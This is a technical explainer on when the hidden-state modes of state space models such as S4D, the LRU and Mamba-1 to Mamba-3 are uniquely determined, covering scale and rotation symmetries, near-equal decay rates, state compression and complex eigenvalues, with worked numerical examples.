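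Sharing the write and read maps across channels also leaves fewer free scale factors. In the earlier example of a layer with 1,000 channels and 16 modes per channel, separate maps would leave 16,000, while shared maps leave 16, one for each mode index. The third mode's values in channels 7 and 8 are therefore comparable in size, because any rescaling multiplies both by the same number. Comparing the third and fourth modes within channel 7 is still meaningless without the read weights.

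### Models that normalize the write and read maps

Later models built on Mamba add normalization that can remove even these 16 factors. *Jamba* (2024), which describes a language model that combines Mamba layers with attention, reports stable training up to 1.3 billion parameters but sudden jumps in the loss at 52 billion (12 billion active for any one token). Its developers traced the jumps to large values inside the Mamba layers and added RMS normalization, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. In *Falcon Mamba*, Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024) saw similar jumps while training a 7-billion-parameter Mamba model and normalized B, C and the step size.

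Normalization also restricts the choice of basis. Suppose B_t has two entries, 3 and 4, which normalize to 0.85 and 1.13. Doubling the weights that produce the first entry changes the vector to (6, 4), which normalizes to (1.18, 0.78). The second mode's write weight has changed too, by an amount that depends on the token, so no fixed adjustment of C can compensate. The released Falcon Mamba code has no learnable parameters in these normalizations, so the only remaining freedom is to reorder the modes or change signs in B and C together.

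The sizes of Falcon Mamba's state coordinates can therefore be compared between modes, unlike Mamba-1's. A large coordinate isn't necessarily important, though, because the layer may give it little weight in its output.

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, also normalize B and C, and then add a learned bias to each. They report that this stabilizes large training runs and let them drop another normalization step from their pure Mamba-3 models. Whether it fixes the scale depends on a detail. Many implementations of RMS normalization end by multiplying each entry by a learnable gain, and *Module rms_norm*, the documentation of an independent version of Mamba-3, describes such a gain. With gains on both B and C, a factor can move between them again, as long as the biases change to match. Mamba-3's modes come in rotating pairs, and both members of a pair need the same factor. (All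 the modes in one of its heads, a group of channels, also share a single decay rate, so the proof for distinct rates doesn't carry over directly.)

| Model | What sets a mode's scale | Scale freedom left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DSS | Trains only the product | None |
| S4D with trained write weights | Write weights start at 1 | One factor per mode |
| LRU | Gain starts at √(1 − \|λ\|²) | One factor per mode |
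| Mamba-1 | Starting weights behind B_t and C_t | One factor per mode, the same for all channels |
| Falcon Mamba | Normalization at every token | Sign only |
| Mamba-3 | Normalization plus learned biases | Sign only without learnable gains, more with them |

In S4D this means one factor for each mode of each channel, unless the channels share weights. In the LRU the factor can be a complex number.

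### Exceptions to the theorem

If the layer never writes to a mode or never reads from it, the outputs don't determine that mode's decay rate, although the theorem still rules out mixing it with the other modes by a change of basis. A trained layer may well contain modes it hardly uses, because weight decay can drive the product of a mode's input and output weights to zero. The decay rates stored for these modes are no evidence of what the layer remembers. A mode with an eigenvalue near zero is also hard to identify, because it passes on only the current input, and most of these layers already have a separate weight that does so.

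The theorem describes changes to the state, but training acts on the weights. Some changes of state basis do not correspond to a weight symmetry, which is a change to the trainable weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. In their smaller S4D experiments, for instance, Gu and colleagues shared A and B across all 128 channels, while each channel kept its own C. Because of this sharing, a mode's scale can only change in every channel at once, as in Mamba-1.

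In other cases the weights can change without changing the hidden state. S4D's eigenvalues depend on the continuous rate a and the step size Δ only through their product, so a rate of −0.105 with a step of 1 gives the same eigenvalue, 0.9, as a rate of −0.0105 with a step of 10. If Δ increases tenfold while a channel's rates and write weights all shrink tenfold, the hidden state is identical at every token. Time constants read from A alone would then be wrong by a factor of ten. In Mamba this rescaling isn't exact, because the model computes Δ_t with softplus, a nonlinear function that generally can't reproduce a tenfold increase at every token.

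Similarly, multiplying the LRU's γ by a factor and dividing the write weights by the same factor leaves the hidden state unchanged. In Falcon Mamba, multiplying all the weights that produce B by the same positive number has essentially no effect, because the normalization divides it out. So two checkpoints can have noticeably different weights and the same hidden state.

### Would two training runs find the same modes?

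The theorem compares different descriptions of one function. Two models trained from different random seeds usually compute different functions, so the proof does not imply that their modes will agree. Gu and colleagues ran most of their experiments with two or three seeds, and Orvieto and colleagues used three, but both report average task performance, and models can perform equally well with quite different modes.

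The theorem shows how to set up a comparison between two runs. For S4D, a researcher could match modes by eigenvalue and then compare the products c_n b_n instead of the raw weights. For Mamba-1, the researcher would first need to match the channels, because two runs can store equivalent channels in different positions. Each mode could then be identified by its list of decay rates across the channels.

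Agreement between eigenvalues alone would be weak evidence that the runs had learned the same thing. S4D starts every run from the same formula for its eigenvalues, and Mamba from the same sixteen rates. Gu and colleagues found that one version of S4D scored 84.96% on images with A and B frozen at their starting values, and 85.75% with both trained. On a task like this, two runs could agree closely on their eigenvalues because changing them does little to improve the score. On spoken words, freezing A and B lowered the same model's score by 14 points, so agreement there would be more informative. The LRU is a better test because it draws its starting eigenvalues at random, although all its runs draw from the same distribution.

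Order and scale also matter when someone merges two models by averaging their weights. Suppose two copies of the two-mode layer have all write and read weights equal to 1, but the second lists its modes in the opposite order. Averaging gives two modes, both with eigenvalue 0.7. Ten steps after an input of 1, the merged layer's output is 0.06, whereas each original gives 0.35. A difference in sign can remove a mode entirely. If a mode's write and read weights are both 1 in one copy and both −1 in the other, the averaged weights are zero.

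## What happens when decay rates are equal or nearly equal?

The proof that the hidden-state basis is unique up to order and scale requires all the eigenvalues to differ. Mamba-2, the 2024 successor to Mamba, violates this condition by design because it gives many modes the same decay.

### Modes with equal rates can mix freely

Suppose m modes share the eigenvalue λ. The part of the transition matrix that acts on them is λI, where I is the m×m identity matrix. For any invertible m×m matrix T,

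T(λI)T⁻¹ = λTT⁻¹ = λI,

so every change of basis among these modes leaves the transition matrix exactly as it was. Modes with different eigenvalues still can't mix. T therefore consists of separate blocks, one for each distinct eigenvalue, and each block can be any invertible matrix.

With eigenvalues 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, T has a free 2×2 block and one free scale factor. That is five free numbers, compared with three if all the eigenvalues were different and nine if they were all equal. The transition matrix still determines the two-dimensional eigenspace for 0.9, but not any axes within it.

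### One memory written twice, or two memories

The effect of this freedom depends on how the layer writes to its modes. In a time-invariant layer with one input and one output, modes with the same eigenvalue contribute scaled copies of the same decaying curve to the impulse response, so their terms merge into one. For example, two modes with eigenvalue 0.9 might have write weights 1 and 2 and read weights 3 and −1. Multiplying each mode's write and read weights gives 3 and −2, so together the modes contribute (3 − 2) × 0.9^k = 0.9^k. Products of 10 and −9 would give the same output.

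The second coordinate in this example is always twice the first, because both decay at the same rate and each input enters the second with twice the weight. A change of basis that subtracts twice the first coordinate from the second keeps the second at zero, so the original two coordinates store the same information. The layer also fails Kalman's controllability test, since B = (1, 2) and AB = (0.9, 1.8) are multiples of each other.

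Two modes merge in this way only if their eigenvalues match in both decay rate and oscillation frequency. Gu and colleagues start all of S4D's modes at the same decay rate but give each a different frequency, which makes the eigenvalues complex and distinct. They advise spreading the frequencies out. When they drew the frequencies at random instead of spacing them by a formula, accuracy on spoken words fell by 3.1 points in one version of S4D and by 0.5 in another.

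S5 and the LRU have many inputs and outputs, so equal eigenvalues don't make their modes redundant. One mode can accumulate the first input channel while another with the same eigenvalue accumulates the second. For these modes, the outputs determine only the product of the write and read maps, which is the matrix that links input channels to output channels. Many pairs of maps have the same product, and any invertible mixing of the modes turns one such pair into another.

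In a selective layer, modes with equal decay rates can hold different contents even with a single input channel, because the write map changes from token to token. Suppose two modes share the decay 0.9, the first input is 2 with write map (1, 0), and the second input is 3 with write map (0, 1). The state is then (1.8, 3). A read map of (1, 0) retrieves the first input, decayed to 1.8, and (0, 1) retrieves the second. After a 45° rotation, the state is (3.39, 0.85), and the rotated read map (0.71, −0.71) still retrieves 1.8. The layer stores the two inputs separately, but their shared decay rate doesn't determine which axes they lie on.

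### Mamba-2 gives a whole head one decay

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced Mamba-2. It divides the channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels each, and replaces the diagonal transition matrix of each head by a single number a_t times the identity. Dao and Gu describe this as a slight loss of expressive power in return for much faster training. With P channels and N modes per channel, the state of a head is a P × N matrix H_t, and the layer computes

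H_t = a_t H_{t−1} + x_t B_tᵀ

y_t = H_t C_t

where x_t and y_t are vectors of P numbers. (A separate term that passes x_t directly to the output doesn't involve the state.) As the blog post *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* shows, the scalar decays can be pulled out of the matrix products, which leaves

y_t = the sum over s ≤ t of (a_{s+1} ⋯ a_t)(C_t · B_s) x_s.

The output depends on the write and read maps only through the inner products C_t · B_s. Replacing B_t with MB_t and C_t with (M⁻¹)ᵀC_t preserves these products for any invertible N × N matrix M, such as a rotation. The public Mamba-2 models have N = 128, so M has 16,384 free entries, whereas a Mamba-1 layer with 16 modes leaves 16 free scale factors. Since the heads in a group share their write and read maps, the same M must apply to every head in the group.

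All 128 modes of a Mamba-2 head therefore share a time constant, so none of them can be the head's "long-term memory". Rochau makes the same point in terms of attention, where shared scalar decay weights past tokens by one common mask, while a general diagonal matrix may need a separate mask for each coordinate.

The extra modes are still useful when they all have the same decay. Dao and Gu tested Mamba-2, in which every mode in a head shares one decay, on a task that requires memorizing key-value pairs and later looking up several of them. Increasing N from 16 to 64 and then to 256 consistently improved accuracy. The gain has to come from writing different pairs in different directions of the state.

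### The convolution and activation bring axes back

The recurrence treats all state axes alike, but the steps that produce B_t and C_t don't. Mamba-2 first computes both by a linear projection of the token vector. It then applies two operations to each coordinate separately. A short convolution mixes the coordinate with its own values at the last few tokens, and then SiLU, an activation function, multiplies each resulting number u by 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

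Suppose a projected write map is (1, −1). SiLU turns it into (0.73, −0.27), and a 45° rotation then gives (0.33, −0.71). The trainable weights act before SiLU, so building the rotation into them means rotating first. That gives (0, −1.41), which SiLU turns into (0, −0.28). No choice of weights can produce (0.33, −0.71), because SiLU never outputs a number below about −0.28.

SiLU even prevents the rescaling that Mamba-1 allows, since doubling its input doesn't double its output. In general, Mamba-2's weights can exactly absorb a change of state basis only if it reorders the coordinates. By this measure, Mamba-2's basis is more tightly fixed than Mamba-1's, but the decay doesn't help fix it. SiLU is also optional. Dao and Gu treat the activation on B and C as a setting to be tuned, and they kept SiLU because the alternatives from work on linear attention didn't improve performance enough to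 replace it.

The recurrence would also allow mixing along the other axis of H_t, which runs over the head's channels. But Mamba-2 multiplies each channel's output by its own gate, and a rotation of the channels wouldn't commute with that multiplication.

So Mamba-2's state basis is privileged. Whether training arranges the contents of the state along it is an empirical question.

### Compressing Mamba-2 with and without a rotation

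*Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (Shang, Cao and Han, 2026) examines five public Mamba-2 models with 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters. It first measures how the energy of each head's state, meaning its mean squared size, is spread over directions. Its measure of effective rank equals 1 if one direction carries all the energy and 128 if all directions carry equal amounts. A head with 93% of its energy in one direction and 7% in another has an effective rank of 1.15.

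The median effective rank per head was between 1.16 and 1.33, depending on the model, and about nine heads in ten had an effective rank of 2 or less. The dominant direction was close to the layer's average write map, with a median cosine of 0.88 to 0.95, and it recurred across different texts. Most of what a head stores is thus a running average that says little about the particular text. (SiLU may contribute to this. Its outputs can't go far below zero, so the write maps don't average out to nothing.)

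A direction with little energy can still matter to the output if the layer reads it strongly. Shang and colleagues therefore looked for directions that the layer both writes and reads strongly, as balanced truncation does. They replaced the two Gramians with averages of B_tB_tᵀ and C_tC_tᵀ over four sequences of 1,024 tokens. This is an approximation, because the theory of balanced truncation assumes constant matrices. From these averages they computed Q, whose r columns span the directions to keep, and replaced B_t with QᵀB_t, C_t with QᵀC_t and H_t with H_tQ.

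The method, called BASS, works because Mamba-2's decay is a scalar, which commutes with any Q. With r = 128, the transformation is a pure rotation, and perplexity didn't change. The weights can't absorb Q because of the convolution and SiLU, so the compressed model has to multiply B_t and C_t by Q at every token. Doing this with a full-sized matrix added less than 1% to prompt processing time.

The table compares BASS with GHOST, an existing pruning method, and with a simpler score that Shang and colleagues ran as a control. GHOST and the control keep the most important native coordinates, the ones in which the model stores its state. The numbers are increases in perplexity averaged across the five models, whose original perplexities range from 10.9 to 25.2.

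| Method | What it keeps | Half the state kept | A quarter kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GHOST | Native coordinates | 1.6 | 111 |
| Control score | Native coordinates | 1.5 | 19.2 |
| BASS, same size in every layer | Rotated directions | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| BASS, size chosen for each layer | Rotated directions | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The headline comparison, 0.3 points against 1.6, combines two improvements. The fairer test of the basis compares the control score with BASS at the same size in every layer, and there the rotation reduces the degradation from 1.5 points to 0.8. The rest of the gain comes from giving more of the state to the layers that need it.

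Perplexity also doesn't reveal a loss of recall. Shang and colleagues planted a five-digit number in a 512-token text and tested whether the model could reproduce it. With the state halved and every layer given the same size, BASS lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points, almost as much as GHOST. Choosing each layer's size separately reduced the loss to 3 points. Most of this information is in a few layers, which have the largest number of useful directions. So the other directions aren't necessarily expendable, even though one direction dominates almost completely in most heads.

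The useful 64-dimensional space that BASS keeps is about a third of the way from random to aligned with the native axes. Shang and colleagues calculated how much of this space the best 64 native coordinates could capture. They got 0.69 to 0.72, on a scale where an aligned space scores 1 and a random space scores 0.55.

Two controls also suggest that the native axes aren't entirely arbitrary. Keeping 64 random native coordinates raised perplexity by 48% to 77% on the four smaller models. Keeping 64 random rotated directions raised it more on three of them, by 79%, 135% and, for the 780-million-parameter model, over 100,000%, but less on the fourth, by 31%. The paper reports one value per model and no spread, so this is weak evidence. Together, the results fit a basis that the activation privileges to some degree but that doesn't separate the state into units one can keep or discard individually.

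The balanced directions aren't a stable replacement for the native ones. When Shang and colleagues repeated the calculation on different texts, individual directions turned by as much as 90°. The 64-dimensional space was much more stable, with an average overlap of 0.76 to 0.91 between texts, against 0.50 for random spaces. They explain that the values that rank the directions are almost equal after the first few. In such cases, the data determine the space that the directions span much better than the directions themselves.

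### When rates are close but not equal

Modes with nearly equal decay rates have the same problem. Eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.94 are different, so a diagonal layer with these eigenvalues has a unique basis up to order and scale. Rotating the two coordinates by 45° gives a transition matrix with rows (0.945, −0.005) and (−0.005, 0.945). A diagonal layer can't store the two entries of −0.005, but setting them to zero changes very little and leaves two modes with the common eigenvalue 0.945. The rotation that the theorem excludes is therefore possible with a small error.

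If both modes have write and read weights of 1, the exact response to a single input is 0.95^k + 0.94^k after k steps, and the approximate one is 2 × 0.945^k:

| Steps after the input | 0.95^k + 0.94^k | 2 × 0.945^k | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1374 | 1.1359 | 0.0014 |
| 36 | 0.2656 | 0.2610 | 0.0046 |
| 100 | 0.0080 | 0.0070 | 0.0010 |

The difference is largest after 36 steps, when it is still below 0.005, from a starting value of 2. It is this small because a decay rate of 0.945 is too fast for one mode and too slow for the other, so their errors almost cancel. In a selective layer, the two modes can hold different contents, so their errors need not cancel. Each mode's error can be up to about 0.035, from a starting value of 1.

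These errors depend on the ratio of the two decay rates, not on the gap between the multipliers. For example, 0.999 and 0.998 are ten times closer together than 0.95 and 0.94, but they give time constants of about 1,000 and 500 tokens, so after a few hundred tokens the two modes have faded by clearly different amounts.

In Mamba-1, a channel's decay rates start at 1 to 16, and the step size multiplies them all by the same factor, so their ratios never change with the step size. Replacing the rates 15 and 16 with 15.5 changes what either mode retains by at most about 1% of the original input. When 1.5 replaces the rates 1 and 2, the largest change is 10% to 15%. Because all channels start with the same rates, one rotation can mix the two fastest modes throughout the layer with little effect on its output. At the start of training, the fast modes are therefore nearly interchangeable, while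 the slow modes are well defined.

However, nearly equal modes are not always close to redundant. With products of 100 and −100, the pair produces 100 × (0.95^k − 0.94^k). This response starts at zero, rises to 6.9 after about 18 steps and then fades. Merging the modes at 0.945 would make the output zero, and deleting the second would make it start at 100. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the size of the modes' joint effect from the size of each mode's contribution.

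### Nearly equal rates make eigenvectors sensitive

In a diagonal layer, we can read which mode decays at 0.95 directly from the weights. Identifying that mode becomes difficult when we have to compute the modes from a dense matrix or infer them from outputs.

Adding 0.005 to both off-diagonal positions of a diagonal matrix with entries 0.95 and 0.94 moves the eigenvalues only to about 0.952 and 0.938, but it turns the eigenvectors by 22.5°. The same change to a diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.5 turns them by 0.7°. In symmetric matrices like these, the angle is roughly the size of the disturbance divided by the gap between the eigenvalues, as long as the disturbance is much smaller than the gap. When the gap is zero, even the smallest disturbance can make the eigenvectors lie along any axes.

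Inferring decay rates from outputs is even less reliable. The earlier method recovered 0.9 and 0.5 exactly from the four outputs 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854. If the last output is rounded to 0.85, the method returns 0.88 and 0.47, which are still close. For 0.95 and 0.94, the first four outputs rounded to three decimals are 2, 1.89, 1.786 and 1.688. From these the method returns eigenvalues of 0.945 and −5.5, and the second describes a mode that grows 5.5-fold and changes sign at every step. Using more outputs helps, but the two-mode response never differs from the one-rate response by more than 0.005, so the two are hard to distinguish when measurement errors are larger than that.

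The rates don't even have to be close. A standard example from the mathematician Cornelius Lanczos compares these two curves:

0.0951e^(−t) + 0.8607e^(−3t) + 1.5576e^(−5t)

0.305e^(−1.58t) + 2.202e^(−4.45t)

Both functions start at about 2.51 and never differ by more than 0.007 at any later time. The first has three modes and the second has two, with no decay rate in common. Two training runs could therefore learn almost the same function with different decay rates and even different numbers of active modes. A researcher comparing the runs mode by mode would find differences that have almost no effect on the outputs.

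### Well-separated rates with nearly parallel modes

Modes can be poorly defined even when the eigenvalues are widely spaced. The HiPPO matrix, from which S4 starts, has eigenvalues −1, −2, −3 and so on, but its eigenvectors are nearly parallel. In the two-state version, with rows (−1, 0) and (−√3, −2), they are only 30° apart, and the problem worsens quickly as the number of states grows.

The usual measure is the condition number of the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors. It equals 1 when the eigenvectors are perpendicular and of equal length, and it becomes very large when some of them almost coincide. For the HiPPO matrix, the condition number grows exponentially with the state size, which is why Gu and colleagues couldn't simply diagonalize it for S4.

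DSS and S4D avoid the problem by dropping part of the matrix, which leaves a matrix with perpendicular eigenvectors. This changes the system, and Yu, Nigmetov and colleagues (2023) calculated by how much in *Robustifying State-space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization*. For any fixed, sufficiently smooth input, the difference between the two systems' outputs shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the state size N grows. But for every state size there is some input on which the outputs differ substantially, because the diagonal system responds too strongly at certain frequencies.

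In one experiment, Yu and colleagues trained models to estimate the amplitude of sine waves with frequencies up to 80, then tested them on frequencies up to 100. For waves above 80, S4D's estimate fell below −4 as the true amplitude rose from 0 to 1. S4, which keeps the part of the state matrix that S4D drops, was far more accurate.

The "perturb-then-diagonalize" method adds a small matrix E to the HiPPO matrix and then diagonalizes the sum exactly. A theorem cited in the paper guarantees that some E of size ε reduces the condition number to at most 4N^(3/2)(1 + ‖A‖/ε), where ‖A‖ is the size of the original matrix. For 64 states and a perturbation one-tenth as large as the matrix, this bound is about 22,500, whereas the exact change of coordinates has entries above 10^25. The paper also proves that the error in the layer's response grows in proportion to ε and only logarithmically with the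 state size. The method finds E by gradient descent on a weighted sum of the condition number and the size of E.

On the Long Range Arena benchmark, the perturbed version of S4D averaged 86.6%, compared with 84.9% for S4D and 86.1% for S4. A perturbed S5 averaged 87.6%, about the same as the original's 87.5%. In a separate image test, performance was best when the perturbation E was between 1% and 100% of the size of the HiPPO matrix.

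The new eigenvalues don't approximate the old ones, as Yu and colleagues state. They argue that this doesn't matter because a good starting point only has to reproduce the system's behaviour. It does matter for interpretability, because two choices of E can give layers with nearly the same response. Each layer has its own unique set of modes, but the two sets need not resemble each other. The modes then depend on the choice of E as well as on the behaviour the layer is supposed to reproduce.

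HiPPO's original coordinates have a plain meaning, at least before training. Each one is a coefficient of the input history written as a sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves. Together, they describe the shape of the past signal. The coordinates all interact through the dense matrix. Diagonalizing removes that interaction, but makes each new coordinate a mixture of many of these coefficients.

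## What do complex eigenvalues leave undetermined?

The two-state HiPPO matrix has real eigenvalues −1 and −2. DSS and S4D drop part of this matrix, leaving one with rows (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.87, −0.5) and complex eigenvalues −0.5 ± 0.87i. At larger sizes, every eigenvalue of the remaining matrix still has real part −0.5 and only the imaginary parts differ, so the modes all decay at the same rate but oscillate at different frequencies.

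The proof for distinct eigenvalues also works with complex numbers, so a change of basis can still only reorder the modes and rescale each one. But the scale factor can now be complex, and multiplying by it can mix a coordinate's real and imaginary parts, so those parts have no separate meaning.

### A mode that turns as it fades

A complex number can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, with its real and imaginary parts as coordinates. Multiplying two complex numbers multiplies their lengths and adds their angles. The eigenvalue λ = 0.9e^{iπ/6} has length 0.9 and angle 30°, so at each token the state shrinks by 10% and turns by 30°. After 12 tokens it is back to its original direction, at 28% of its original length. The time constant is 9.5 tokens, the same as for the real eigenvalue 0.9.

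Suppose the write and read weights are both 1 and the layer outputs the real part of the result. In an equivalent layer, the coordinate is multiplied by i, which turns it by 90°. Its write weight is i and its read weight is −i. The table follows a single input of 1 through both layers:

| Steps after the input | First layer (real, imaginary) | Second layer (real, imaginary) | Output of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
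| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.78, 0.45 | −0.45, 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0, 0.73 | −0.73, 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.53, 0 | 0, −0.53 | −0.53 |
| 12 | 0.28, 0 | 0, 0.28 | 0.28 |

Two layers can produce the same output even when the real part of a coordinate in one is the imaginary part in the other. More generally, replacing the write weight b with sb and the read weight c with c/s leaves the output unchanged for any nonzero complex number s. The magnitude of s scales the coordinate, and the angle of s shifts its phase, or direction in the complex plane.

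A researcher might find that the real part of some mode is large after every opening bracket. The real part measures the state along one direction in the plane, and an equivalent layer could have that direction on its imaginary axis or anywhere in between. As with real modes, comparisons between tokens and contributions to the output are the same in equivalent layers. For example, in both layers the state three steps after the input has turned by 90° and kept 73% of its length.

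The phase can be fixed by convention, but more than one convention is sensible. One is to make the write weight a positive real number, so that a positive input always enters along the positive real axis. Another is to set the read weight to 1, so that the real part of the state is the mode's contribution to the output. Both can hold at once only when the product cb is real and positive. In S5 and the LRU, each mode has a separate complex write weight for every input channel, so in general no single choice of s makes them all real.

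### Two real coordinates that rotate together

Two real coordinates can also represent the same mode, one for the real part and one for the imaginary part. Multiplying by λ then means applying a 2×2 matrix with rows (0.78, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.78). For a general eigenvalue with length ρ and angle θ, the rows are ρ(cos θ, −sin θ) and ρ(sin θ, cos θ). A transition matrix that is diagonal in complex coordinates is therefore block-diagonal in real ones, with these matrices as its blocks. Each new value in a pair depends on both old values, so neither coordinate evolves independently.

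The eigenvalue fixes more than the plane. Doubling only the first coordinate changes the rows to (0.78, −0.9) and (0.225, 0.78), which no longer describe a rotation with equal shrinking in all directions, so the architecture can't store that block. It can store the result of rotating both axes together or scaling them equally, and a reflection only reverses the direction of rotation. Relative lengths and angles in the plane therefore have a meaning, although the axes don't.

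Apart from the reflection, this freedom consists of two real numbers, an angle and a scale. Two real modes with different decay rates also leave two numbers free, but their axes are fixed. If an oscillating pair's block always rotates by 0° or 180°, the block is a multiple of the identity, and the pair is as unconstrained as two real modes with equal decay rates.

### Conjugate pairs and the number of modes

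A complex state generally gives a complex output, but these layers must produce real outputs. One convention pairs each mode with another whose eigenvalue, write weight and read weight are the complex conjugates of its own, with imaginary parts of opposite sign. The imaginary parts of the two contributions cancel, and the sum is twice the real part of either one. The other convention stores only one mode from each pair and takes the real part of the output.

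S4D stores N/2 complex modes to represent a state of N real numbers. Gu and colleagues explain that it stores one mode from each conjugate pair and includes the other implicitly by doubling the real part. Rochau writes DSS, S4D, S5 and the LRU in a common form that has a complex state and takes the real part at the output, so none of them has to store both members of a pair. The factor of 2 doesn't change what a layer can compute, because the read weights can absorb it.

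The number of oscillating modes in a state of a given size depends on how a paper counts. Under S4D's convention, a state of size 64 contains 32 modes. If a paper counts complex coordinates instead, a state of size 64 contains 64 modes and takes 128 real numbers to store. Solozabal and colleagues illustrate their analysis with a system of order 10 whose conjugate symmetry limits it to at most five separate oscillations. If a layer stores both partners of a conjugate pair, they have to be removed together, because deleting only one leaves an imaginary part in the output.

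The outputs still determine 2N real numbers for a state of size N. Each of the N/2 oscillations accounts for four of them: a decay rate, a frequency, and the real and imaginary parts of the product of its write and read weights.

Taking the real part also leaves the direction of rotation undetermined. Replacing λ, b and c with their conjugates reverses the state's rotation but doesn't change the output for real inputs. In a layer with one input and one output, two modes with conjugate eigenvalues can therefore be replaced by a single mode, just as two modes with equal eigenvalues can.

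### How models choose their starting frequencies

S4D has several initialization schemes. S4D-Lin sets the continuous-time eigenvalues to −1/2 + iπn for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so mode n makes exactly n turns in one time constant. S4D-Inv sets them to −1/2 + i(N/π)(N/(2n + 1) − 1). With N = 32, which gives 16 complex modes, the S4D-Inv frequencies range from about 0.1 to 100 turns per time constant, but half of the modes make fewer than three.

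The LRU's starting eigenvalues are drawn at random from a ring in the complex plane, so both the decay rates and the angles vary between modes. Orvieto and colleagues conclude that the distribution of these eigenvalues determines whether a model can handle long-range dependencies, and that the specific formulas of earlier models aren't necessary. So there is little reason to attach much meaning to the starting frequency of any individual LRU mode.

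Solozabal and colleagues examine the S4D schemes as sets of filters, each of which responds most strongly to one frequency. They object that the step size Δ changes decay and frequency together, so doubling Δ halves both a mode's time constant and its period in tokens. Their alternative, S4D-DFouT, sets the eigenvalues of the token-by-token recurrence directly and spaces their angles evenly around the circle.

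| Starting scheme | Decay | Frequencies | Effect of the step size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S4D-Lin | Same for all modes | Evenly spaced | Changes decay and frequency together |
| S4D-Inv | Same for all modes | Mostly low, a few very high | Changes decay and frequency together |
| LRU | Random within a range | Random | Has no step size |
| S4D-DFouT | Same for all modes | Evenly spaced around the circle | None |

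In one test, the layer had to reproduce its input after a delay. S4D-Lin did about as well as S4D-DFouT at a step size of 0.002, the theoretical optimum, but at 0.003 its learned kernel was distorted.

A large step size can also make different frequencies indistinguishable. The layer updates only once per token, so frequencies that differ by a whole number of turns per token produce the same rotation. With Δ = 0.1, the fastest S4D-Inv mode in the example should make slightly more than five turns per token, but it has the same eigenvalue as a mode that turns once in 39 tokens. Solozabal and colleagues show that restricting every mode to less than half a turn per token prevents this.

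Discretization can make different modes coincide, so the modes may not be unique. In S4D-Lin with Δ = 0.1, mode 5 turns by 90° per token and mode 15 by 270°, which is the same as −90°. Since they also decay at the same rate, their eigenvalues are conjugates and the two modes merge. The same happens to modes 6 and 14, 7 and 13, 8 and 12, and 9 and 11. The 16 modes that were distinct in continuous time therefore start training with only 11 distinct oscillations. Checking that eigenvalues are distinct has to be done after discretization.

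Frequencies can reflect real structure in the data. Solozabal and colleagues found that S4D models trained on images fed in one pixel at a time learned kernels concentrated on the pixels around the current one in the image. The pixel directly above is one row of tokens back in the sequence, so a mode that completes one rotation per row would help pick it out. But they report this pattern in the full kernel, which is a sum over all modes, so it doesn't show that any single mode picks out that pixel.

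### Why Mamba-3 brought rotation back

Mamba-1 uses real eigenvalues by default. According to *Mamba-3 Part 2*, this simplification didn't hurt language modelling but did weaken the model's ability to track a changing state. The simplest test is parity, which means determining whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A rotating state can solve it by turning 180° at every 1 and not turning at a 0. More generally, turning 360°/m at every 1 counts the 1s modulo m.

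Mamba-3 computes the angle of each rotation from the current token. Lahoti and colleagues trained one-layer models on parity sequences of up to 160 tokens and tested them on sequences of 256. Mamba-3 reached a scaled accuracy of 100%. Mamba-2 scored 0.9%, Mamba-3 without rotations scored 2.3%, and a version whose angles didn't depend on the input scored 1.6%, all no better than guessing. So the model needs rotations that depend on the input for this task.

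A single real coordinate can track parity by changing sign at every 1, so parity doesn't require complex numbers. Mamba's earlier implementations can't make that sign change because they allow only positive multipliers. Counting modulo 3 does need a plane, because the state has to turn by 120°.

### The same outputs without a rotating state

For one pair of real coordinates, written as a complex number, the recurrence is

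h_t = α_t e^{iθ_t} h_{t−1} + b_t x_t

y_t = Re(c_t h_t)

where α_t is the decay, θ_t is the angle for token t and Re means the real part. (The weight b_t includes the step size.) Let Θ_t = θ_1 + … + θ_t be the total angle so far, and define a new state g_t = e^{−iΘ_t} h_t, which undoes all the rotation up to token t. Multiplying the first equation by e^{−iΘ_t}, and using Θ_t − θ_t = Θ_{t−1}, gives

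g_t = α_t g_{t−1} + (e^{−iΘ_t} b_t) x_t

y_t = Re(c_t e^{iΘ_t} g_t)

The rotation has moved out of the transition matrix and into the write and read maps. The transition matrix keeps only the real decay α_t, which both coordinates of the pair share. Unlike the earlier changes of basis, this one rotates from token to token.

An input at token s contributes α_{s+1} ⋯ α_t Re(c_t e^{i(Θ_t − Θ_s)} b_s) x_s to the output at token t, so the angles Θ_s and Θ_t affect this contribution only through their difference, the rotation between the two tokens. Many transformers represent the distance between tokens similarly, using rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors they compare by angles proportional to position. Mamba-3's angles also depend on content. Its full update rule also adds a share of the previous token's input, and Lahoti and colleagues prove that the same substitution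 still works.

With the eigenvalue from the table, a single input of 1 makes h_t rotate in the plane. If we count angles from that token, the first coordinate of g_t falls from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81 at successive tokens, while the second stays at zero. The outputs still oscillate because the read map for g_t rotates. If a second input of 1 arrives three tokens after the first, h_t is (1, 0.73) and g_t is (0.73, −1), and both give an output of 1. Every input enters h_t in the same direction and then rotates, whereas the direction in which an input enters g_t depends on when it arrives and stays fixed as the input fades.

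The choice between them changes what a researcher will find in the hidden state. Consider an idealized parity solution that writes to the state once, at the start, and has no decay. The rotating state reverses at every 1, so its direction shows the parity. The state g_t never changes, and only the accumulated angle Θ_t contains the answer. A classifier trained on g_t alone would find nothing. (A trained layer keeps writing to its state, and since those writes depend on Θ_t, g_t may contain some information about it.)

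This matters in practice because Mamba-3's optimized code computes the non-rotating version, g_t, as Rochau notes. To continue a sequence, the software has to carry the accumulated angles with the state. A researcher who saves g_t also needs those angles to recover the rotating state.

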